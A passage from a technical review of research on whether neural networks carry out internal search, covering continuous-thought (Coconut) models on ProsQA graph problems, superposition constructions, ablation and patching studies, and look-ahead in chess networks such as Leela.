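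Brauer and colleagues also compared the dots with written reasoning on the same equations. In written reasoning, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values formed in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately, but across many positions. The hidden computation looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over the dots than like written reasoning without the words.

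## Continuous thoughts on graph problems: is there a breadth-first search?

A continuous thought feeds a result back into the network's first layer, which a row of dots does not do. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, used such thoughts in a method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). They concluded that the thoughts carry out a breadth-first search on graph problems, one depth at a time. Later studies found the pattern they based this conclusion on in networks without continuous thoughts. Much smaller networks trained from random weights provide better evidence for a search.

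### Replacing the steps in stages

Coconut adapts the internalization curriculum of Deng and colleagues. GPT-2 first learns to write every step of a solution. In stage k, Hao and colleagues replace the first k steps with continuous thoughts, using one per step for graph problems and two per step for school mathematics. The model must write the remaining steps and the answer. After six stages of five epochs each, the graph model writes only the answer, and it continues training this way until epoch 50.

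The training error is computed only on the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to resemble the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict what follows.

The graph problems come from ProsQA, a set of questions about invented categories. One example gives 23 statements, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Each statement is a directed edge. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, so the answer is lempus. Tom is also a dumpus, which has no outgoing edges, and every terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus. Chains of statements lead to scrompus from Alex and Davis, but not from Tom. On average, the graphs have 23 nodes and 36 edges, and the shortest route to the answer has 3.8 edges.

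The written steps include only the correct route. Dumpus and fompus never appear in them, so the steps are a chain of thought but not a search trace. If the trained network searches, it did not learn the search from its training text.

Hao and colleagues also trained several variants. Guessing would score 50 per cent on ProsQA.

| Training | ProsQA (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
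| Steps written out | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Same curriculum, a fixed token for each thought | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the steps | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Continuous thoughts without the curriculum | 76.1 | 14.4 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain comes from the curriculum. A model trained with the same curriculum, but with nothing in place of the deleted steps, came within 1.5 points of Coconut. On mathematics, continuous thoughts added 10 points or more. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be what limits models on ProsQA.

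Oddly, a model does much worse when it writes the steps. The reason may be the shortcut that Frydenlund found on star-shaped graphs, where a model looks up each node from the previous one. Deleting the early steps removes the previous node from the text, so the model has to work out the next node from the question.

### Reading a frontier from the next word

To see what the thoughts contain, Hao and colleagues stopped them early and had the model write the remaining steps in words. After one thought, the text should continue with the second step, "Every terpus is a brimpus", so the first invented word names a child of Tom. They computed the probability of each child by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name. After two thoughts, the same method gives probabilities for the grandchildren.

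In an example from Hao and colleagues, the graph has a node for a person called Alex, with four child nodes. After one continuous thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to lempus. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is a child of a different node, grimpus. A greedy search would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues interpret the probabilities as estimates of how promising each node is, and the change between thoughts as the elimination of bad branches. Across the test set, the model spread probability more evenly among the leading candidates after the first thought than after the second. The probabilities also separated correct nodes from incorrect ones more clearly near the ends of the branches.

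This is weak evidence of a search. Any language model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is uncertain, whether or not it has explored each one. The second reading could also come from a network that found the answer some other way and then named the node before it. Finding that node is easy in Tom's graph, because only brimpus leads to lempus.

The curriculum also trains the skill that the readout measures. In stage 1 the model learns to name the right child after one thought, and in stage 2 it learns to name the right grandchild after two. A network can retain this skill without using it to answer the question.

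### How one vector can hold every node reached

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search in principle. They constructed weights for a two-layer transformer that decides which of two candidate nodes is reachable from a starting node. After c thoughts, the current thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

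Here V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, and u_v is the vector for node v. These vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the sum keeps the nodes apart. Dividing by the square root gives the thought length 1 as well. One pass extends the set as follows:

1. In the text, a marker follows each edge. The first layer copies the edge's source and target nodes to that marker, into separate parts of its vector.
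2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every marker whose source node it contains. It finds them by the inner product of the thought with the source's vector, which is positive for nodes in the set and zero for all others. Attention then adds the target nodes to the thought.
3. The MLP removes nodes whose weight is below a threshold, which clears out noise from the attention, and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

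After the last thought, the network compares it with the two candidates and picks the one with the larger inner product. For Tom's graph, the thoughts would be:

| Thought | Nodes added | Nodes in total | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Tom | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 7 | 0.38 |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | 9 | 0.33 |

The third thought has an inner product of 0.33 with lempus and 0 with scrompus.

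The number of continuous thoughts needed grows with the graph's diameter, the longest distance between connected nodes. For a constant-depth transformer that writes ordinary tokens, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps on a graph with n nodes. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that such a transformer must take more steps with ordinary tokens than with continuous thoughts.

Zhu and colleagues describe each thought as a superposition of several search traces, but their formula contains only a set of nodes. The final vector encodes that Tom is a lempus but not the route to that conclusion. Set-merging in ordinary transformers produces the same kind of result, except that here the set grows by one edge per pass instead of doubling with each layer, so the construction meets the minimal definition of internal search in the same way. It also requires a token for every node, which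 isn't available in chess, where researchers have also tried continuous thoughts.

### A trained two-layer network

To see whether training finds such weights, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA questions with routes of three or four edges, giving each node its own token. The network's accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts and about 75 per cent with written steps or with answers alone. A 12-layer network that wrote its steps reached only 83 per cent.

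They then measured how much attention each new thought paid to the edges in the question:

| Edges | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| source reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| source on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| on the frontier and on the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

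The first two rows agree with the construction, though the contrast between them fades by the fourth thought. In the last row, edges on the correct route received 1.2 times as much attention as the average frontier edge at the first thought and 3.7 times as much at the fourth. This looks like a search that favours promising branches, whereas the constructed network treats all branches alike.

The preference might only reflect the training, in which the network has to output the i-th node of the correct route after i thoughts. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained another network to output a randomly chosen frontier node instead. It was just as accurate, and its thoughts favoured the correct route in a similar way, even though it could have learned which route was correct only from the final answers. This suggests that the network evaluates nodes by where they lead.

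The frontier itself is less surprising, because a network trained to name a random frontier node does best by giving all of them equal probability, which directly rewards representing the frontier. With correct nodes as targets, a network that can't yet tell the branches apart will also spread its probability over them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), from the same group, analyses this training process mathematically. None of these measurements shows that later thoughts build on the nodes in earlier ones, and showing that would require an intervention.

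### The same pattern with fixed tokens

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated Hao and colleagues' frontier measurement on the whole test set and compared several models based on GPT-2. Their main control follows Coconut's curriculum but replaces each thought with a fixed, learned token. Like the dots, these tokens can't carry a result back to the first layer.

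The control showed the breadth-first pattern as strongly as Coconut did, which is evidence against the pattern coming from feeding hidden states back. In both models, the probability of the correct node rose from one depth to the next, and the spread over the candidates narrowed. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the pattern was arguably clearer in the control than in Coconut.

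The readout alone doesn't create the pattern. GPT-2 without this training put almost no probability on the candidate nodes, and a version trained to write the steps became worse at deeper levels. Aswal and colleagues also disturbed the curriculum by mixing in examples from other stages with a probability of 30 per cent. This model still fed its hidden states back, but its pattern was reversed, with high probabilities for shallow nodes and lower ones for deep nodes. So the pattern depends on the curriculum, as one would expect if it reflects the skill of naming the next node. (The measurements stop at a depth of four because few ProsQA graphs go deeper.)

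### Deleting the thoughts

Next, Aswal and colleagues removed all thoughts at test time. The table shows accuracy for the GPT-2 models.

| Model | ProsQA (%) | ProsQA, thoughts deleted (%) | Mathematics (%) | Mathematics, thoughts deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written out | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
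| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut can answer ProsQA questions without its thoughts, but it needs them for mathematics. CODI, which learns to match the hidden state of a model that writes out its steps, also loses much of its accuracy on mathematics without its thoughts. Its ProsQA score stays the same without them, but this is less informative because CODI does about as poorly there as the model that writes out its steps.

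The drop to 7.7 per cent probably overstates how much the model calculates in its thoughts. Hao and colleagues' model scored 16.5 per cent after training on answers alone, so a model that had only lost its extra computation should score higher than 7.7. Removing the thoughts may disrupt Coconut simply because it always had them before the answer in its last training stage.

The model with the disturbed curriculum did better at mathematics without its thoughts, scoring 39.1 per cent. It may have gone back to writing the steps, since its mixed training still included examples with written steps from other stages. Its score is close to the 41.9 per cent of the model that always writes them. In the Llama version, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.7 to 49.4 per cent, which is not far below the 53.3 per cent of the model that writes its steps. Counting the steps in its responses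 would show whether this explanation is right.

### What the question positions can do

Deleting the thoughts shows whether the model can manage without them, but not what they contribute when they are present. To measure that, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different problem with a different answer and copied in hidden states from the original problem. They scored each position, or group of positions, by how far it restored the original output:

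$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

KL measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those on the original problem. A recovery of 1 means the copied states fully restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect. On ProsQA, copying states from the question positions restored much of the output, but copying the thoughts restored none of it, even when Aswal and colleagues copied them all at once. On mathematics, copying all the thoughts gave the strongest recovery in the two GPT-2 Coconut models and in CODI.

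The thoughts also barely change while GPT-2 works on a graph. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any rule that Aswal and colleagues fitted. In the constructed search, each thought contains new nodes, so for Tom's graph the cosine similarity between successive thoughts would be 0.58, 0.65 and 0.88 (identical thoughts would score 1). So Coconut's GPT-2 is not running that search in its thoughts.

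The thoughts still have some influence on the network's answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in them that the training error is most sensitive to and amplified these by up to 100 times. This changed answers to graph questions much more often than amplifying random directions did. But such strong amplification produces thoughts unlike any the network normally generates, so the result shows that the network can respond to these directions but not that it relies on them.

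None of this rules out an internal search while the model reads the question. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and set-merging needs only four to cover eight edges, more than the longest ProsQA route contains. GPT-2 can't use exactly this method, because each position can attend only to earlier text and a statement may come before the one it leads to. Even so, it may have enough layers to search the graph before the first thought, and if it does search then, deleting the thoughts would leave the search intact.

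The network could also take a shortcut by ignoring the direction of the edges and choosing the nearer candidate. Counted this way, lempus is three edges from Tom and scrompus is six, so the shortcut gives the right answer. It may often work in ProsQA, because the wrong candidate always descends from a different starting node, and the program that builds the graphs stops most new nodes from descending from both. One could test for the shortcut with graphs where the wrong candidate is nearer when direction is ignored. A network that searches along the edges in their given direction should still choose correctly.

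### Where superposition appears and where it collapses

*The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) looks for superposition in ordinary language models, language models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small networks trained from scratch.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the ordinary models with Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training. Instead of choosing one token, it feeds back an average of the likely tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, replacing one such mixture with its most likely token hardly changed the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without the replacement was 0.996. The replacement removed little information because the average mixture was only about as uncertain as a 95-to-5 split between two tokens. Many mixtures combined punctuation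 marks or similar tokens, which have little to do with alternative solutions. But even when the researchers gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, from the middle layers on the network processed the result much like a single token.

They attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. In Pythia-1B, another language model, an equal mixture of tokens led to a confident prediction in the last layers. With random weights, the same network's predictions stayed uncertain, and confidence grew gradually across pretraining checkpoints.

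For the other models, they compared accuracy on ProsQA with and without continuous thoughts.

| Model | With thoughts (%) | Thoughts deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
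| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the logit lens to read the thoughts of the fine-tuned GPT-2. The final answer dominated from the start, whereas a model that writes its steps favoured the next node on the route until the last step. This is compatible with the frontier that Hao and colleagues saw in a similar model, because the frontier appears when the model has to write the next step, and by then its thoughts already point to the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the network finds the answer in one pass by a shortcut and then copies it from thought to thought. Their evidence supports the single pass and the copying, but it doesn't show that the method is a shortcut. They acknowledge that the model may have internalized the steps, which they did not test.

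The two-layer networks trained from scratch behave differently. Their thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept a good deal on its wrong neighbours. Without the thoughts, the two-layer network's accuracy fell to 13.8 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two candidates in each question. It may have named some other node, since training taught it to name a node near the start when it has had few thoughts. As with Coconut on mathematics, part of the loss could come from an unfamiliar format.

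Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the presence or absence of superposition to pretraining and to width, the number of entries in each hidden state. Pretraining can't fully explain the difference, because small networks that first learned to write out the steps still developed superposition. Among networks with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and a width of 768 scored 96.0 per cent with continuous thoughts and 30.9 per cent without them, while one with twelve layers and a width of 320 scored 72.4 per cent with them and 70.0 per cent without. A wide vector can hold many nodes at right angles to each other, which the construction by Zhu and colleagues requires.

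Depth may matter more than they suggest in their main text, where they state that adding layers doesn't lead to shortcuts. When they repeated the training with other random seeds at a width of 768, accuracy with two layers was about 65 points higher with thoughts than without, and the gap was much smaller with eight and twelve layers. In the deeper networks, the final answer also appeared early in the thoughts. A network with enough layers to solve the graph in one pass gains little from thoughts, which could also explain the GPT-2 result.

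### How the thoughts affect one another

A breadth-first search also implies that thoughts influence one another in a particular order. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, each thought affects later ones through the thought right after it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, traced such influences in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. They set one thought to zero and measured how this changed the answer probabilities they read out at each later thought.

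In models that write their reasoning, each step mainly affected the next one. Among continuous thoughts, the strongest effects often skipped steps, and in Coconut an early thought frequently affected the last one directly. This doesn't match a search that grows by one layer of nodes per thought. However, Li and colleagues measured it on school mathematics and common-sense questions, so we can't infer from it how Coconut handles graphs. A thought of zeros is also unlike anything a model processes in normal use.

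Li and colleagues tested for superposition using yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways when sampled repeatedly. They scored each thought by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities. In the model's usual output, one answer dominated from early on, but when they read the hidden states with a different prompt, both answers kept noticeable probability until the last thought. They conclude that a thought can retain an alternative after the output has begun to favour one answer. However, they selected questions the model was uncertain about, and a model can keep two answers open without following a separate line of reasoning for each.

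### The best case for superposition

Defenders of superposition can reply that the negative results come mostly from networks that don't need it. A twelve-layer GPT-2 can answer ProsQA questions in one pass, so its continuous thoughts have little to add. Two layers of set-merging reach only two edges, but the two-layer networks trained by Zhu and colleagues solved problems with routes of three or four edges. In those networks, each thought attends mostly to edges that a breadth-first search would follow. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues doubt that superposition is common, but they also found signs of it in networks of this size, and accuracy fell sharply when they deleted the thoughts.

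The defenders can also point out that the fixed-token control might be searching too. It produces the same frontier pattern as Coconut, so the pattern doesn't depend on feeding hidden states back, but both networks could have searched the graph while reading the question.

This is a good defence of superposition in small networks, but it means dropping the original claim about GPT-2's thoughts. It also predicts that a two-layer network with fixed tokens will fail on routes of three or four edges, because such a network cannot carry the set of reached nodes from one pass to the next. If the network succeeded, the case for superposition would be much weaker even in small networks.

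An experimenter could also edit the set directly. In Tom's graph, this would mean subtracting the vector for brimpus from the second thought and adding the vector for rorpus, which leads to scrompus. If the network extends the set as the construction does, its third thought should contain scrompus but not lempus, and its answer should change to scrompus. If it still answers lempus, the nodes in its thoughts are probably a by-product of training.

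## Chess networks trained on the products of search

Unlike a graph problem, a chess position doesn't list its future states, so a network that looks ahead has to represent moves that haven't been played. Chess engines' searches produce preferred moves, evaluations and whole game trees. Researchers have trained networks on all three, and also on written commentary that they later replaced with continuous thoughts.

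### Learning from visit counts

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search towards moves worth trying, and the value predicts the result of the game. The search visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

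Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the policy learns from these searches. If a search visits move a N(a) times and the policy gives it probability p(a), training minimizes

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log p(a)$$

The policy therefore learns which moves a search came to prefer, but not which continuations led to that preference.

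The Leela network in most of the studies below is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own position in the input, and attention runs in both directions. The score of a move depends only on the final hidden states of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Playing without search and with one forward pass per move, the policy has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

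### A rook move two turns away

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this single pass uses future moves. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that each had one winning line and that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White mates with a rook move to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's moves separately.

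For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change should leave intact the cues that both networks use. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched one square, replacing its hidden state with the one from the run on the changed board. In the example, patching had the largest effect at the changed square in early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in late layers.

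The effect is the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

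One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, seems to carry information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight for this connection to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. This was a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The drop was smaller in most puzzles, so the network probably has other ways to carry this information.

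Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, the "rook heads" could work out what the rook would attack from its new square. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the third move's landing square, except for the link to the square the piece came from, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

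Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square, given the first move's. It was right in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The weaker version of Leela would be a stricter baseline, since it has learned a lot about chess but fails on these puzzles.

Leela outputs only the knight move, so a probe that finds the rook move is detecting more than the move Leela is about to output. The interventions also show that Leela's output depends on what the network stores at the square the rook will move to. This is stronger evidence of look-ahead than anything from the networks trained on A* traces.

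The results of Jenner and colleagues are not yet evidence of internal search. Following one line of play to its end is a stepwise computation that does not require comparing lines, and they say they did not test whether Leela compares them. Their puzzle selection also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, against 47 per cent before selection, and the results are weaker when it lands on a different square.

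### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and grouped the puzzles by where the moves land. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in some groups and almost none in others. Probes found the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but still not often. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, particularly when the line ended in checkmate.

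When the opponent's reply landed on a square not shared with the other moves, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any group, although probes could read some information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in such puzzles may be obvious. A search that couldn't represent surprising replies would be of limited use in a two-player game.

Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave about equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is close to what internal search predicts, because disrupting one candidate's continuation should favor the other. But the comparison may be very simple. Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. The network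 could follow each line separately and compare them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. That would still meet the minimal definition of internal search, since there would be two candidates whose evaluations depend on where they lead. Cruz does not claim to have separated planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its attention and MLP layers down into sparse features and listed the 100 that most affected each of the top two moves. On average, the two lists shared only 7 per cent of their combined features, which the researchers interpret as parallel reasoning. The low overlap partly reflects the architecture, since the network scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends. Overlap was highest,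 at 13.7 per cent, when both moves started from the same square.

A more informative intervention used a position where capturing on h7 with the queen was checkmate. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent. A feature that marks squares covered by an enemy rook was active on g7 but not on h7, and copying it to h7 lowered the probability to 9.3 per cent. The network's evaluation of the capture therefore depends on whether it represents the square as defended. But this involves only one possible reply, and a rule about defended squares could handle that without look-ahead.

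### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's choice. Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to see which move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which stopping at an earlier layer would have given the correct move but the full network played a different one. In about 46 per cent of them, the winning line ends in checkmate.

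The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still present in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the final attention layer, so the last MLP must have displaced it.

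Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They calculated which direction in the hidden states makes it choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the states the opposite way at layer 13. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering along random directions helped much less.

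In these positions, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits, so the training target would have favoured that move. Most of these positions probably never came up in training, so the network's preference for safety, which works in ordinary games, carried over to them.

The network could also have done better with very little search. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, its value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. A program that played out just these two moves and compared the values would have picked the correct one. Any comparison Leela makes within a single pass is less reliable than an explicit comparison by the same network one move later.

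### Chess from engine evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on a different product of search, the chess engine Stockfish 16's estimates of the probability of winning. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the engine search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Their transformers, with up to 270 million parameters, learned to predict the estimate from a position and one move.

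To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction. The program therefore compares the candidate moves, and any look-ahead inside the network would have to follow after a move it was given. The largest model reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. (When the top five moves all looked at least 99 per cent certain to win, Stockfish helped choose between them, because the network tended to wander in won positions.)

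The table compares this model with Leela and Stockfish. The Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, come from games between the programs.

| Player | Search during play | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

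Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation but not reproduce it exactly. They rule out memorization because almost every new game soon reaches positions absent from the training data, which contained only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions.

These results support the claim that the network approximates Stockfish's evaluations. They don't establish whether it approximates the algorithm behind them, since a large set of heuristics could also generalize to new positions. The researchers varied the depth of a smaller model while keeping the number of parameters fixed. It solved 79.5 per cent of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. These figures are compatible with either search or heuristics. The deeper networks were also narrower, which could have offset the gains from a search that moved ahead one step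 per layer, and a search that doubled its reach with each layer wouldn't need 32. Applying Jenner and colleagues' patching to this network would be a more direct test.

### Game trees written as text

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, use "internal search" differently from this report. Their model writes out a game tree before it chooses a move. They call this internal because the model does everything in one response, whereas in their "external search" a separate program builds the tree and calls the model for each position. In this report's terms, the written tree is a search trace.

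The starting model was a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on game records in text form. Given a position, it lists legal moves with an estimate of each move's chance of winning, and it can also write the position that results from a move. For chess, the estimates in its training data came from Stockfish.

The model was then trained further on a mixture of 60 per cent such examples and 40 per cent written-out search trees. The trees follow minimax, which scores a position by assuming that both players choose their best moves. The model evaluates the current position, writes out the positions after its most promising moves, evaluates the replies, and passes the results back up the tree to the current position. The prompt sets the tree's depth and its breadth, which is the number of moves to expand at each position.

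Playing strength rose with the amount of text the model wrote. The largest trees tested had a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, so the model wrote and evaluated up to 20 further positions. In one example, the model initially ranked the wrong move first, but found the only winning move after following its top three moves one step further. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. Shape is a weaker check than the one Valmeekam and colleagues applied to A* traces, because a tree can have the right number of branches and still pass the wrong value back to the start.

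External search also improved the model's play. Before the training on trees, the model's estimated rating was 2923 without external search, 2988 with 100 simulations, and 3209 with 2,000. The model's direct evaluation of a position evidently leaves out a good deal of useful search.

None of this shows how training on trees changed the computation inside the network. Because the model evaluates all the moves before it starts the tree, these first evaluations could be compared with those of a model trained equally long on plain evaluations alone. If they are better, some benefit of training on trees persists even when the model doesn't write one. Any look-ahead could still come partly or wholly from Stockfish's search results, which the model had already learned from. Changing a value in the written tree would show whether the chosen move depends on that value.

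### Commentary replaced by continuous thoughts

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, applied Coconut's method of replacing written steps with fed-back hidden states to chess. It fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a general language model, on 12,002 positions. Each position came with Stockfish's best move and an explanation in five sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement. The explanations are checklists with no tree of moves and replies, so the model had no written search to internalize.

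Each stage of the curriculum replaced one section with two continuous thoughts. Legal moves made up 46 per cent of answers after the first stage, 48 per cent after the second and 19 per cent after the third, and Kshirsagar stopped the curriculum there. The main experiments use the second-stage model, which uses four continuous thoughts and still writes the last three sections before its move.

Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent. The reward penalized illegal moves and scored legal ones using Stockfish's assessment. A model that wrote all five sections reached 52 per cent after similar training. The test set had only 100 positions, so the 13-point gain is about twice its standard error if one treats the two results as independent samples. False claims of checkmate fell from 19 to none, and part of the gain may come from the model no longer declaring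 the game over.

Move quality did not improve, with the model choosing Stockfish's top move in 9 or 10 per cent of positions throughout. Kshirsagar considers this about as good as choosing a legal move at random, assuming ten per position. Ruoss and colleagues count roughly 30 legal moves per position, so the model may be somewhat better than chance, but it is still very weak.

To test what the thoughts contribute, Kshirsagar ran both models under six conditions:

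| In the four thought positions | Legal before reinforcement learning (%) | Legal afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| one fixed vector, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
| random noise of matching size | 48 | 60 |
| nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| zeros | 1 | 9 |

(The 58 per cent comes from the same model as the 61. Kshirsagar attributes the gap to small numerical differences between runs.)

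The fixed vector and the noise contain no information about the board, and neither made a measurable difference. A repeat with 1,000 positions on the final model gave the same result, but removing the thoughts reduced performance by a small, statistically significant amount. The model never receives a vector of zeros in training, so the collapse with zeros doesn't show that it depends on the content of its thoughts.

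Kshirsagar concludes that the thoughts mainly shaped the weights during training and that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption. The experiment does not fully support the first conclusion, because it did not include a model trained with fixed tokens in place of thoughts, the control that Aswal and colleagues used for graph problems. The three sections of remaining text could also explain why the thoughts matter so little. Legality is also a poor test of look-ahead, because it depends only on the current board, except for the rule that a move must not leave the king in check.

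### Do results leave more inside than traces?

Leela provides better evidence of internal look-ahead than any of the models trained on written trees or commentary. But Jenner and colleagues intervened on a future move inside the network, while Schultz and colleagues measured playing strength and output accuracy. The evidence for Leela may therefore be stronger partly because researchers have examined it more closely.

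There is also reason to expect a real difference between Leela and models trained on search traces, because Leela has to match the outcome of a search in one pass, with no text in which to store the search. If the best move depends on a rook move two turns later, the network can find it only by representing that continuation or by using a cue that stands in for it. A model that learns to write search trees can write the continuation down, and then needs little more than a rule for producing the next line. Training on results therefore does more to push a network to represent continuations in its activations, but it equally pushes the network to learn good cues, and the forgotten puzzles show that such cues can override the look-ahead.

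The Leela studies don't establish whether training on search results caused the look-ahead. The weaker network that Jenner and colleagues used to select puzzles is another version of Leela, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. A matched control would have the same architecture and train on the same positions, but learn to predict the moves of strong human players. If patching the third move's square had the same effect in that network, it would show that a network can learn look-ahead from good moves whether or not search produced them. Another copy could train on written search trees, with the trees omitted for some positions, as Dualformer does with mazes. The same patching experiment could then measure how much look-ahead remains when the network answers without a tree.

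## Language models that reason without writing the steps down

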